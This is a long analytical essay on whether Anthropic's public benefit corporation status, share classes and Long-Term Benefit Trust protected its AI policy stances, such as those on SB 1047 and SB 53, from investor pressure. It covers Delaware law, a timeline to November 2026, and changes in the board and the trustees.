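# Whether Anthropic's Governance Insulated Its Policy Stances from Investor Pressure

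## Anthropic, its funders and how insulation can be tested

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco that develops Claude, a family of large language models. Seven former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, including the siblings Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president. Most of its revenue comes from businesses, which use Claude for tasks such as programming and accounting and pay according to how much they use. Revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.28 billion. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) attributes about 80 per cent of that to those usage fees.

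Anthropic also tries to shape AI law by writing to legislators, endorsing or opposing bills and spending money on politics. Its policy stances can lead to legal duties for the company itself, and its investors may have reasons to dislike them. Anthropic has an unusual corporate structure, which it presents as a way to weigh the public's interests alongside those of its shareholders. A company's governance is the set of rules that determine who chooses its leaders and what those leaders owe to whom. Governance insulates a stance that is costly to investors if it is the reason the stance survives their pressure. People disagree about whether Anthropic's structure has done this and about what would count as evidence.

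### Why a company that warns of catastrophe needs so much capital

Anthropic's charter gives its purpose as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of ...". The founders gave their reasons in Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). They thought AI might matter as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions, and they were not confident that it would go well. Anthropic first published the prospectus for its share sale, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October 2026. In it, the company repeated the warning to prospective shareholders, telling them that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) compared that passage with Dario Amodei's own estimate of a 10 to 25 per cent chance that AI destroys humanity.

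In its 2023 account of its governance, Anthropic gave two reasons for building the technology despite these beliefs, and for raising large sums to do it. It argued that useful safety research requires work on the most advanced models, which are expensive, and that a company can move its competitors towards better practice only if it is commercially viable. When Anthropic (2021) announced its first funding round, of $124 million, it said the money was for "computationally-intensive research". Anthropic had about 40 staff at the time of its second round, and the lead investor was Sam Bankman-Fried, head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

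The sums are now far larger. According to Kahn, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and future models in the six months to June 2026, and $2.4 billion on computing to serve its customers. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, counted $542 billion to $567 billion in commitments for future computing power and infrastructure. Kahn's total, which includes chip leases, was up to $750 billion. Anthropic owes much of this money whether or not it uses the capacity, while many of its customers can cut their use or leave at short notice.

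Anthropic depends on investors because it has to be able to pay for computing power before it knows how much its customers will buy, not because of past losses. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) noted that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, with positive cash flow in the first half of 2026. The share sale of November 2026 raised a further $91.6 billion for the company, and Anthropic (2026) reported that Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and four other technology firms bought another $26 billion of stock privately at the same time. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have invested in Anthropic, but they also rent it computing power, compete with it and buy its products.

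### Boards, share classes and trusts

A share in a company normally carries a claim on its profits and a vote. Shareholders elect a board of directors, which appoints and supervises the chief executive. The chief executive hires the other managers, and the managers run the company from day to day. A letter to a legislator will usually come from the managers, but shareholders can still influence it by changing who is on the board.

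Anthropic's 2023 account lists the ways this arrangement ties directors to shareholders. Shareholders elect directors, can remove them, and are the only ones who can sue them for neglecting their duties. Companies also often pay directors in shares, so a director's own wealth rises and falls with the share price. Anthropic argued that all of the main mechanisms of accountability push directors to put shareholders' financial interests first, whatever the law allows them to consider.

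A company can change the arrangement by issuing shares of different kinds, or classes, that separate the vote from the profit. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ordinary shareholders | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
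| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| F | The founders' company | 50.1 per cent of the total on general matters | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

A trust is a legal arrangement in which trustees hold property and must use it for a set purpose or for someone else's benefit. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust) holds a share that gives it the right to elect most of Anthropic's directors. Its trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company.

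Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and a stated public purpose. Few PBCs trade on a stock exchange. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) lists the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade among those that do, both much smaller than Anthropic. Anthropic conceded in 2023 that PBC status gives directors latitude without making them answerable to anyone new, and said it added the Trust for this reason.

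### Four routes from investors to a policy stance

Investor pressure can mean any influence funders have on the company's decisions. Funders can exert it in at least four ways, and a governance structure that blocks one may not block the others.

Votes and board seats are the most visible forms of investor pressure. Shareholders can elect directors who share their view of a bill, or remove directors who do not. When Anthropic created the Trust's special stock in 2023, it also created a board seat for its newer investors to fill, so that their views would be directly represented. Company charters and public filings record such powers, which makes them fairly easy to study. In a Reuters story that KSL published as *Who controls powerful AI?*, Jeffrey Dastin and Ross Kerber wrote that Anthropic had "insulated itself from investor pressure". Their evidence concerned voting power and board elections.

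An investor without votes can still attach conditions to its money. Amazon has committed up to $33 billion, part of which becomes available only when Anthropic reaches certain milestones, according to *Anthropic's S-1*, a guide to the company by the share-trading firm Augment. Nothing suggests that any of those milestones concerns policy. But an investor that has yet to hand over money has leverage that it loses once it has paid, and a supplier of scarce computing power has similar leverage. Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that its cloud suppliers might "prioritize their own compute needs". Contracts record such terms, but companies often keep the important ones confidential.

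An investor can also make an informal request. For example, a partner at an investment fund may call the chief executive and suggest that the company stay out of a fight over a state bill. The request has no legal force, and managers may ignore it or take it seriously because they will want the fund's money again next year. Outsiders learn of such a conversation only if a participant talks or if a court case or official inquiry makes the messages public.

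Managers may also infer what investors want from sources such as press coverage, and act on it before anyone asks. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, a June 2026 preview of the share sale, included the suggestion that PBC status might lead some investors to value the stock less. Managers who expect to raise money in a few months may decide that a bill is not worth endorsing publicly. They may also cut a paragraph from a letter, or not write the letter at all.

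This last route leaves very little trace, because investors make no request and managers often make no decision. Even internal documents may not reveal the real reason, since a manager who drops a proposal for fear of investors can record a different, valid one, such as a flaw in the bill. The voting structure does not remove this pressure, because managers who cannot be outvoted still need capital. The Trust may weaken it if managers care more about what its directors think than about the next funding round. But Anthropic said in 2023 that it did not expect the Trust to intervene in day-to-day decisions or ordinary commercial strategy, and it is not clear that a letter about a bill would fall outside those categories.

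### A four-part test

To show that governance insulated a particular stance, one has to establish four things:

1. The stance was costly to investors.
2. Investors pressed against it.
3. The stance held.
4. Governance, rather than the founders' own wishes, was the reason it held.

Sarah Kreps, a Cornell professor whom Ortutay interviewed, said the real test of Anthropic's promises comes when public benefit "becomes costly". Many stances may never reach that point. Anthropic has described public benefit and commercial success as "often strongly synergistic", and a reputation for safety can help it sell software to cautious businesses. A rule may also burden competitors more than it burdens Anthropic. There is some evidence that Anthropic's stances could be costly. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company had told investors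 its safety positions might bring backlash and disproportionate regulation. However, prospectuses list risks broadly, so the passage is better evidence that a cost is possible than that it is large. The cost could also vary among investors. A rule on advanced models could hurt Google, which develops such models, and barely affect a pension fund.

**Pressure.** A stance is evidence of insulation only if some investor opposed it. Opposition is the hardest part to document, for the reasons just given. If the structure works well, shareholders may know that they cannot win a vote and not bother to complain, and their silence will look the same as indifference. The test is therefore more likely to miss real insulation than to find it where there is none. Comparison with companies that lack such a structure can partly correct for this.

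**Persistence.** Companies rarely reverse themselves in public. More often they ask for amendments, go quiet or support a bill once it is certain to pass. In California, a company can take a "support if amended" position, which means it would back the bill only if legislators made changes it names. If they make those changes, a reader has to compare the original and amended bills to tell whether the company kept its stance or weakened it in negotiation.

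Founders' beliefs can explain why a company took a stance. Governance is needed to explain why the stance survived only if investors would otherwise have reversed it. A block of founder votes can protect the founders from investors, but only a body that can overrule the founders could protect the mission if they came to agree with the investors. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that the Trust cannot determine everyday decisions and would have to go through the effort of removing directors. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum goes further in *What could be more topical on the EAF*, doubting that the company's governance would hold up under real pressure at all. Testing that prediction requires a case in which investors applied real pressure.

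Holding a costly position for years does not prove that a company's governance insulated it from investors, as an invented example shows. Northfield makes crop-spraying drones, and an independent trust elects most of its board. It backs a law on safety inspections that will cost it $40 million a year, a tenth of its profit. It keeps to its position through two years of attacks from rivals, and the law passes. But its shareholders are pension funds that never raised the matter, and its founder had campaigned for inspections long before starting the company. With the same founder and shareholders, a company without the trust would have done the same.

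The survival of Northfield's stance is evidence that the trust works only if the stance would have been less likely to survive without an effective trust. Suppose that it had a 90 per cent chance of surviving whether or not the trust protects it. Its survival then gives no reason to believe that the trust works. Now suppose that investors with most of the ordinary votes had demanded that Northfield drop its support, and had threatened to replace the board. If the stance still had a 90 per cent chance with an effective trust but only a 20 per cent chance with an ineffective one, its survival would be four and a half times as likely if the trust works.

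### Timeline, 2021 to November 2026

A governance mechanism cannot explain a policy stance that came before it. The founders' Class F share, for example, dates only from November 2026.

| Date | Kind | Event |
|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | Funding | Anthropic raises $124 million in its Series A round |
| 2021 | Governance | Series A documents provide for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee", the forerunner of the Trust |
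| April 2022 | Funding | Sam Bankman-Fried leads the Series B round |
| May 2023 | Funding | Series C round closes |
| 2023 | Governance | Anthropic creates Class T stock for the Trust and a board seat for newer investors |
| September 2023 | Funding | Amazon agrees to invest up to $4 billion |
| October 2023 | Funding | Google agrees to invest up to $2 billion |
| May 2024 | Governance | The Trust elects a director, Jay Kreps |
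| July 2024 | Policy stance | Anthropic takes a "support if amended" position on SB 1047, a California AI safety bill |
| August 2024 | Policy stance | Anthropic tells California's governor that the amended bill's benefits probably outweigh its costs |
| June 2025 | Policy stance | Dario Amodei publicly opposes a ten-year federal moratorium on state AI laws |
| September 2025 | Funding | Series F round raises $13 billion |
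| September 2025 | Policy stance | Anthropic endorses SB 53, a California bill on AI transparency |
| February 2026 | Funding | Series G round raises $30 billion |
| February 2026 | Military use | Anthropic refuses to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons; President Trump tells federal agencies to stop using its products |
| February 2026 | Company policy | Anthropic revises its own safety policy |
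| May 2026 | Funding | Anthropic raises $65 billion in its Series H round, at a valuation of $965 billion |
| June 2026 | Governance | Anthropic files a confidential draft prospectus |
| August 2026 | Court ruling | A federal district court largely sides with Anthropic in the military dispute |
| September 2026 | Court ruling | A divided appeals panel upholds the supply-chain-risk designation, which restricts the use of Anthropic's products in defence work |
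| 26 October 2026 | Governance | Anthropic publishes its prospectus |
| November 2026 | Governance | The founders' company receives the Class F share |
| 19 November 2026 | Funding | Public trading in Anthropic's shares begins |
| 20 November 2026 | Funding | The $93.5 billion share sale closes, together with the $26 billion private sale of Class N stock |

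## What public benefit corporation law permits and requires

Anthropic was already a PBC in 2021, before it took any of the policy stances in the timeline, so its legal form is one possible explanation for them. Whether it does explain them depends on what the law requires of directors and who can sue them if they fail to do it. Anthropic is a Delaware company, and the state's rules for PBCs are in eight short sections of the Delaware Code, the *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter. On matters those sections don't cover, a PBC follows the same law as every other Delaware corporation.

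### The duty to balance

A PBC's charter must name at least one specific public benefit that the company will promote. Almost anything can qualify, since the legal definition covers any positive effect, or reduction of a negative effect, on people or interests other than shareholders in their role as shareholders. Anthropic's 2021 charter committed it to developing AI "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", according to the software developer Simon Willison (2026). Later charters replaced this phrase with "for the long-term benefit of humanity", the wording Anthropic uses in its prospectus.

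Neither version mentions legislation. Directors can cite this purpose to support a safety bill if they think it would prevent a disaster, or to oppose the same bill if they think it would put a less careful developer ahead.

The board must balance this public benefit with the interests of shareholders and of people the company affects, but the law does not rank or weight the three. This may be why Anthropic and its lawyers have described the duty in different ways. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, its 2023 account of its governance, Anthropic wrote that Delaware law "expressly permits" directors to balance these interests. In its prospectus, it tells shareholders that it is "required" to. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who designed the Trust as the company's outside counsel, wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the form "allows" the board to pursue profit and mission together.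 These descriptions are compatible because directors must consider all three interests but decide how much each one counts.

A director who makes a balancing decision has met their duties to the company and its shareholders if the decision is informed, disinterested, and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A judge therefore has no ground to intervene merely because they would have struck a different balance.

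The PBC rules require directors to be disinterested, but owning the company's stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest in a balancing decision. A director with $100 million in Anthropic shares could vote for the company to oppose a bill because it would lower the share price, and the law could still treat that director as disinterested. Paying directors in stock therefore still ties their interests to those of shareholders, even in a PBC.

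### Who can sue

Members of the public cannot enforce the balancing duty, even though Anthropic's purpose is to benefit humanity. Directors owe no duty to a person merely because that person would gain from the public benefit or because the company's conduct affects them.

A PBC's shareholders can sue only if together they own at least 2 per cent of its shares or, if the shares trade on a national exchange, either 2 per cent or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. An ordinary Delaware corporation has no such minimum for a derivative suit, in which a shareholder sues on the company's behalf, according to a legal casebook on the H2O platform. A PBC's shareholders therefore have weaker rights in this respect.

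Anthropic's flotation changed who can meet the threshold for suing. At the May 2026 valuation, a 2 per cent stake was worth about $19 billion, which only a few very large investors could have held. *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the company was worth about $1.5 trillion at its listing. A $2 million holding, about 1/750,000 of that value, is now enough. The rule counts shares rather than votes, so it does not exclude partners with non-voting Class N stock. A hedge fund that thinks Anthropic gives up too much profit for safety could sue, and so could a charity that thinks it gives up too little. To bring a derivative suit, either would need to have owned shares when the board made the decision being challenged.

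A successful plaintiff might not get any money from the directors. Delaware lets a company's charter free its directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. A failure to balance counts as neither unless the director had a conflict of interest or the charter says otherwise. If the charter has the usual exemption, a shareholder would probably sue for a court order changing the decision.

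### Reporting, and giving up the status

At least every two years, a PBC must send its shareholders a statement on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The statement must include the board's objectives, its standards for measuring progress, facts about the results, and an assessment of success. The law lets the board choose those standards itself and does not require the company to publish the statement, although the company's charter or bylaws can require publication or the use of someone else's standard.

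A Delaware company can give up PBC status more easily now than in 2017. The code then required approval from two-thirds of the company's voting stock, under a section that Justia's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) lists as "Certain amendments and mergers; votes required". Delaware has since dropped that special vote, so the general rule for charter amendments applies. The board proposes the change, and holders of a majority of the voting shares must approve it, unless the charter requires a larger vote.

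Investors cannot end Anthropic's public benefit corporation status without the board's approval, and they could not win the shareholder vote against the founders' majority. The general rule requiring board and shareholder approval offers much less protection if the board and founders agree that the status has become a burden.

### A bill that would lower profits

Suppose Anthropic's board is deciding whether to endorse a bill that would require outside testing of every advanced model before release. Staff expect the bill to cost the company $500 million a year. The directors read the estimate, ask questions about it, and vote to endorse the bill.

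If Anthropic were an ordinary corporation, a shareholder with a single share could bring a derivative suit claiming that the directors had used the company's influence against its own interests. The suit would almost certainly fail. Under the business judgment rule, Delaware courts presume that directors acted on good information, in good faith and in the honest belief that they were serving the company, and do not second-guess the result. Taking a position on a bill falls well within the discretion this rule gives directors. The board could say that customers prefer a company they trust, or that one clear law would be cheaper than a dozen conflicting ones, and it would not have to be right. The shareholder would also struggle to show any loss, because the legislature imposes the cost and might have passed the bill anyway.

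An ordinary board would face more legal risk if it gave no business reason at all, for example if its minutes recorded that the directors expected the bill to cost shareholders money they would never recover, and supported it because it might save lives. In 2010 a Delaware court ruled against the controlling directors of Craigslist, the classified advertising site, who had defended an anti-takeover measure as a way to preserve the site's public-service culture. The judge held that directors of a for-profit company could not use such a measure to put that culture ahead of the company's value to its shareholders.

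In a PBC, the same minutes would help the directors by showing that the board had balanced the cost to shareholders against the public benefit. A shareholder with $2 million in stock could still claim that the board had given investors' interests no real weight, but would have to overcome the legal protection for informed and disinterested decisions.

The added protection is probably small. An ordinary board can usually avoid the problem by recording a plausible business reason, and it could easily find one for most AI bills. PBC status mainly allows directors to be candid about their motives. It might matter more for a stance so expensive that no business reason for it would be believable. None of this affects a letter that managers send without asking the board, unless a shareholder complains that the directors should have stopped it.

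The law would protect the directors equally if they carefully considered the bill and decided to lobby against it because $500 million a year was too much. A shareholder who cares about safety could claim that the directors had neglected the public benefit, but the directors would have the same defence. If a model later caused harm that outside testing would have prevented, the victims might have other claims against Anthropic, but the balancing duty would not give them one.

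PBC status matters more when someone wants to buy the company. Stavros Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor whom Ortutay interviewed, cited Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter in 2022. He said the offer was so far above the valuation by Twitter's advisers that the directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought Musk was the wrong person to police public debate. The directors of a PBC could have weighed the public's interest against the price. The status could therefore protect a policy stance indirectly, by letting the board turn away a buyer who would reverse it.

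### Safety law as one of Anthropic's own goals

The argument that policy advocacy serves Anthropic's charter became stronger in 2026, when the company explained how it interprets the charter. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) assesses the company's progress towards five goals and ends with a commentary from the Trust. Anthropic has made this first report public and plans to publish one every year, twice as often as Delaware law requires.

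Anthropic lists its goals on the web page for its *Public Benefit Report*. It wants the technical problems of AI safety solved, democracy and global stability strengthened, prosperity expanded and AI's benefits shared by everyone. The remaining goal is for AI safety to be "a universal practice backstopped by law", which the company explains as industry norms sustaining safe practices and regulation enforcing them. In her foreword to the report, Daniela Amodei writes that Anthropic controls some of these outcomes directly and can achieve others only with partners, including governments.

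If safety law is part of how the company defines success, directors can count support for a safety bill as work on the public benefit when they weigh that benefit against shareholders' financial interests. They do not have to justify it as public relations or a favour to regulators. A shareholder who objected to an endorsement would have to explain why the board should not pursue an objective it had announced to investors. Anthropic's policy page supports the same reading. There Anthropic argues that only governments can set industry-wide rules with the force of law, and it lists measures it has advocated for, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for AI developers.

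This evidence has limits. Anthropic took its positions on SB 1047 in 2024 and endorsed SB 53 in 2025, so a goal it published in 2026 may describe what the company was already doing rather than explain why it did it. The company also wrote the goal itself and can rewrite it. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), which announced a new charitable fund in October, lists safety research, biomedical research and discounts for nonprofits as examples of the mission work the company does in-house. It does not mention policy advocacy, though the short list may not have been meant to be complete. The company also ruled out using the fund's Anthropic shares for lobbying or political giving.

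The larger problem is that "backstopped by law" leaves open how strict the law should be. In October 2026, *Politico* published a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, and that it read as if business interests had won out over safety. Even if Hashim is right, the draft would put some AI safety rules into law. A board could cite the same goal to support either bill, so the goal does little to stop investors' preferences from influencing the choice.

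### How much the form leaves to the board

Experts who spoke to Ortutay for the Associated Press in November 2026 were concerned that Anthropic's arrangements give it wide leeway in deciding how to measure whether it benefits society. Sarah Kreps of Cornell doubted that people inside the "Silicon Valley bubble" would ask the right questions about what public benefit means. She also wondered whether AI companies would rethink their safeguards as competition grew, including from Chinese models with fewer restrictions.

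Ortutay quoted no direct reply from Anthropic, only its prospectus, in which the company says the trustees are independent enough to ensure that it strikes the balance "appropriately". Daniela Amodei comes closer to an answer in her foreword, where she writes that Anthropic has made significant progress towards its charter but that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith", and offers the annual report as proof. Publishing goals and results makes it easier for outsiders to notice when the company falls short, but it does not resolve Kreps's worry, because the people whose judgement Kreps questions also choose the goals.

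Gadinis was more hopeful about disclosure. He expected investors and others to ask a listed company many more questions, and the company to answer them partly to earn the market's trust. This scrutiny could reveal that Anthropic had quietly dropped a stance. But managers might also drop a stance to protect the market's trust, so the same scrutiny could increase investor pressure.

Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, told *The Verge* that the Trust and the founders hold the real power over governance. She said people can either trust them to balance society's interests properly or not. Tangermann, who quoted her remarks, claimed that a listed Anthropic would be "first and foremost" beholden to its shareholders. He may turn out to be right about the pressure, but he is wrong about the directors' legal duty, which the listing does not change.

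Delaware law thus permits Anthropic to take a policy stance that costs its investors money, but does not require it to take or keep one. The board could have declined to endorse SB 53 without taking on more legal risk, and an ordinary company with the same directors could almost certainly have endorsed the bill too. PBC status alone therefore made the endorsement only slightly more likely to survive investor pressure, if there was any. The directors' views matter far more, and those depend largely on who elects them.

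## The Long-Term Benefit Trust before the share sale

Anthropic set up the Trust so that people with nothing to gain from its profits would choose most of its directors. The idea dates from 2021, but Anthropic planned the Trust's first election for 2023 and used the time in between to rework the legal structure and look for trustees. The arrangement gave a small group of trustees considerable power over who sits on the board, but much less over what the company does between elections, including the letters it writes about bills.

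### The 2023 design

The trustees' main power comes from their Class T stock. Morley and colleagues explained that the stock would let them elect one of five directors at first, then two, and finally three. Each step depended on how much time had passed or how much money the company had raised. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a June 2024 post on the blog AI Lab Watch, dated the last step to November 2024. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post quoted the underlying rule, which set the date as the earlier of 24 May 2027 and eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion.

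By investing, investors therefore brought forward the date when Trust-elected directors could outvote the rest of the board. They kept buying shares on these terms, perhaps because they did not mind the Trust or expected that it would rarely act against their interests.

Yasmin Razavi of the venture capital firm Spark Capital holds the board seat that Anthropic created for its newer investors alongside the Trust's stock. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, says that earlier versions of the charter required either her approval or that of 61 per cent of the board for certain matters listed in an unpublished agreement. A Trust-elected majority of three directors out of five, or 60 per cent, could not have approved those matters alone. Nothing suggests that policy positions were on the list, and the rule was gone from the charter by October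 2026.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust, so its trustees manage it to further an aim, whereas most trusts have beneficiaries who can sue the trustees for neglecting them. The trustees must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic strikes the same balance that the law requires of a PBC's directors. A trustee who wanted the company to back every safety bill, whatever the consequences, would arguably be breaking the Trust's rules.

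Trustees serve one-year terms, and the sitting trustees elect their successors. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search. The trustees must consult the chief executive and the directors about new appointments, and one of those directors represents investors. Because terms are short, the other trustees can easily replace a trustee who neglects the job, but also one who dissents. Anthropic's 2023 description said the trustees must have no financial interest, but it did not apply that condition to the directors they elect.

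### Extreme events and ordinary strategy

Anthropic expected the Trust to deal mainly with "extreme events" and other long-range issues, and to leave ordinary commercial strategy alone. As an example, the company said the Trust could make sure that managers had reason to test future models for catastrophic risks, or to give those models "nation-state level security", instead of putting speed to market above everything else.

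A position on an AI bill can be a long-range choice or ordinary strategy. A bill that requires developers to test advanced models for catastrophic risks would turn Anthropic's own example into law, so lobbying to weaken it would be a long-range choice. A position on planning permission for data centres looks more like ordinary strategy. Much of the work on any bill also consists of small decisions, such as whether to propose an amendment, meet a legislator's aides or soften a paragraph. These decisions look routine individually, even if together they settle how strict the law will be.

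The subject of safety bills falls within the Trust's concerns, but the known procedures do not bring such bills to the trustees. The charter entitles the Trust to advance notice of certain actions, and loops gives the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of a majority of the shares as two examples. The 2024 charter gave the trustees five days to intervene in a sale of stock carrying half the votes or more. There is no sign that a letter to a legislator triggers a notice.

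The trustees' right to information is more useful here. Under an agreement with the company, they can request any information reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose. The company can refuse for reasons such as protecting confidential customer information or avoiding effort clearly out of proportion to the benefit.

Suppose the trustees hear in June that managers plan to oppose a testing bill that the legislature will vote on in August. They can ask for the staff's analysis and tell the chief executive that they disagree. If he goes ahead anyway, their only formal remedy is to replace directors they have elected and hope that the new board overrules him in time, which is hardly realistic for a single bill. But he might take their advice if he expects to deal with the same trustees for years.

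### How many directors the Trust had elected

The trustees did not fill board seats as soon as they gained the right to. The original plan, according to AI Lab Watch, was for them to elect a director in September 2023. Anthropic did not announce the first director they chose, Jay Kreps, until May 2024.

| Date | Event | Seats the Trust could fill | Sitting directors it had elected |
|---|---|---|---|
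| September 2023 | Anthropic announces the Trust | 1 of 5 | None |
| May 2024 | Jay Kreps joins the board | 1 of 5 | 1 of 4 |
| July 2024 | Second step of the phase-in | 2 of 5 | 1 of 4 |
| November 2024 | Final step of the phase-in | 3 of 5 | 1 of 4 |
| May 2025 | Reed Hastings joins | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| 13 February 2026 | Chris Liddell joins | A majority | 3 of 6 (inferred) |
| 14 April 2026 | Vas Narasimhan joins | 4 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
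| 22 May 2026 | Kreps resigns | 4 of 7 | 3 of 6 |
| 7 October 2026 | Kreps's seat is still vacant | 4 of 7 | 3 of 6 |

The count for February 2026 is an inference. Anthropic did not say who had chosen Liddell, so loops assigned him to the Trust by elimination, since the other seats had known holders. Anthropic may instead have been counting Daniela Amodei as a Trust director, because the Trust may have gained control of her seat in 2024 and left her in it. When Anthropic announced Narasimhan's appointment in April, it said that Trust-appointed directors now made up a majority. Both explanations fit that statement, but under the second, the majority included a founder.

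On the more natural count, directors chosen by the Trust outnumbered the others for 38 days before the autumn of 2026. They gained this majority after Anthropic had taken its positions on SB 1047 and SB 53. Palazzolo, a reporter at The Information, still listed seven directors on 18 May. Kreps left four days later, and loops presumed that he had a conflict of interest.

His departure left three Trust-elected directors facing the two Amodeis and Razavi. The chief executive, if he is a director, breaks ties on matters in which he has no conflict of interest, so Dario Amodei could win any such vote that split evenly. The vacancy lasted through the confidential filing of the draft prospectus in June and a revision of the charter in September, when the company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

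The trustees could have ended this situation by electing someone. Directors who knew that may have treated the Trust as the majority holder all along, so the number of seats it had filled probably understates its power. Its right to fill seats overstates that power, since between November 2024 and May 2025 the trustees could have chosen three directors but had chosen only one, perhaps because the Trust itself was two members short for much of that time.

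They chose four people, mostly business leaders, none of whom had made a career in AI safety. Kreps ran the data company Confluent, Hastings co-founded Netflix, and Narasimhan heads the drug company Novartis. Liddell had been chief financial officer of Microsoft and a deputy chief of staff in the White House. Daniela Amodei praised Narasimhan for his experience in "one of the most regulated industries". That experience may help a board that has to judge proposed rules.

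### From AI safety to national security, law and economics

Of the five original trustees, only the chair remained by October 2026.

| Trustee | Background | Announced | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Clinton Health Access Initiative, a health charity | September 2023 | |
| Kanika Bahl | Evidence Action, a development charity | September 2023 | By October 2026 |
| Zach Robinson | Effective Ventures US, a group of charitable projects | September 2023 | By October 2026 |
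| Jason Matheny | RAND Corporation, a policy research institute | September 2023 | December 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | Alignment Research Center, an AI safety group | September 2023 | April 2024 |
| Richard Fontaine | Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank | June 2025 | |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Former justice of California's Supreme Court | January 2026 | August 2026 |
| Ben Bernanke | Former chair of the US Federal Reserve | July 2026 | |
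| Christopher Stubbs | Harvard astrophysicist | October 2026 | |

Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that one of the trust's five places was still empty after Stubbs joined.

The Trust's membership may have changed because the issues around AI did. In 2023 the main worry about AI was what future models might do. By 2026 governments were disputing who could buy AI chips, and Anthropic was in court with the Pentagon. When Fontaine joined, Anthropic cited the connection between AI capabilities and geopolitical risks. In Anthropic's announcement of Bernanke's appointment, Daniela Amodei said his judgement would help the company anticipate how AI affects "workforces and economies around the world". Someone who has run a central bank or served on the National Security Council is used to political pressure, and may also be better placed than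 a researcher to judge a bill.

The less favourable reading is that the Trust lost the members best able to tell whether a safety rule would work. Mowshowitz thinks it looks like a good governance body, "not an AI safety body". In its prospectus, Anthropic still said the Trust was meant to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, but none of the four trustees at the time had come from AI safety research. If managers had agreed to an amendment that quietly removed the useful part of a testing requirement, these trustees might not have noticed without outside help.

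The change may not reflect a loss of interest in catastrophic risk. Bernanke had recommended *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Matheny stepped down to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work, and Christiano left to join the US government's AI Safety Institute. Experts in AI safety policy tend to have jobs that make it awkward to oversee an AI company. Still, the Trust had more than two years to find a replacement with Christiano's expertise, and it made four other appointments in that time. On safety bills in particular, the less favourable reading seems stronger to me.

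### Whether shareholders could overrule the Trust

Anthropic disclosed from the start that large enough supermajorities of shareholders could change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. It called this a "failsafe" and defended it by saying that the Trust was an experiment and that few such designs are right the first time. The required supermajorities would grow as the Trust gained power, but Anthropic did not give the percentages.

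In 2024 AI Lab Watch began arguing that nobody could assess the Trust without seeing its terms. If shareholders could easily abolish the Trust, they might never have to, because trustees who knew this would avoid provoking them. The blog said there was no obvious good reason to keep the terms secret unless they were weak. But strong terms might have been awkward to publish too. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within days after staff and investors revolted. Anthropic's investors and customers might not have welcomed proof that a few outsiders could cause similar trouble, so the secrecy is poor evidence that the terms were weak.

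The charter contains some of the numbers. AI Lab Watch obtained a copy from the state of Delaware and published the thresholds for amending the parts that protect the Trust. Shareholders could meet them in the two ways shown in the table. Preferred stock is the kind that investors buy in funding rounds.

| Route | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate votes | A majority of the founders' voting stock, of Series A preferred stock and of other voting preferred stock | 75 per cent of the founders' voting stock, 50 per cent of Series A and 75 per cent of other voting preferred stock |
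| One combined vote | 75 per cent of all votes, not counting the Trust's | 85 per cent of all votes, not counting the Trust's |

Investors could not use the separate votes without the founders. They could win the combined vote against the founders only if the founders and their allies held no more than 25 per cent of the votes, or 15 per cent from November 2025. The charter did not show how the votes were distributed. Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, told *Time* in May 2024 that Amazon and Google, the two investors that critics worried about most, held no voting shares, so their stakes would not count towards a supermajority. His answer did not cover the other investors.

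These thresholds protected better against investors acting alone than against investors and founders acting together. If the founders had decided a safety position was too expensive and the trustees had objected, the founders could have joined investors to rewrite the Trust's powers.

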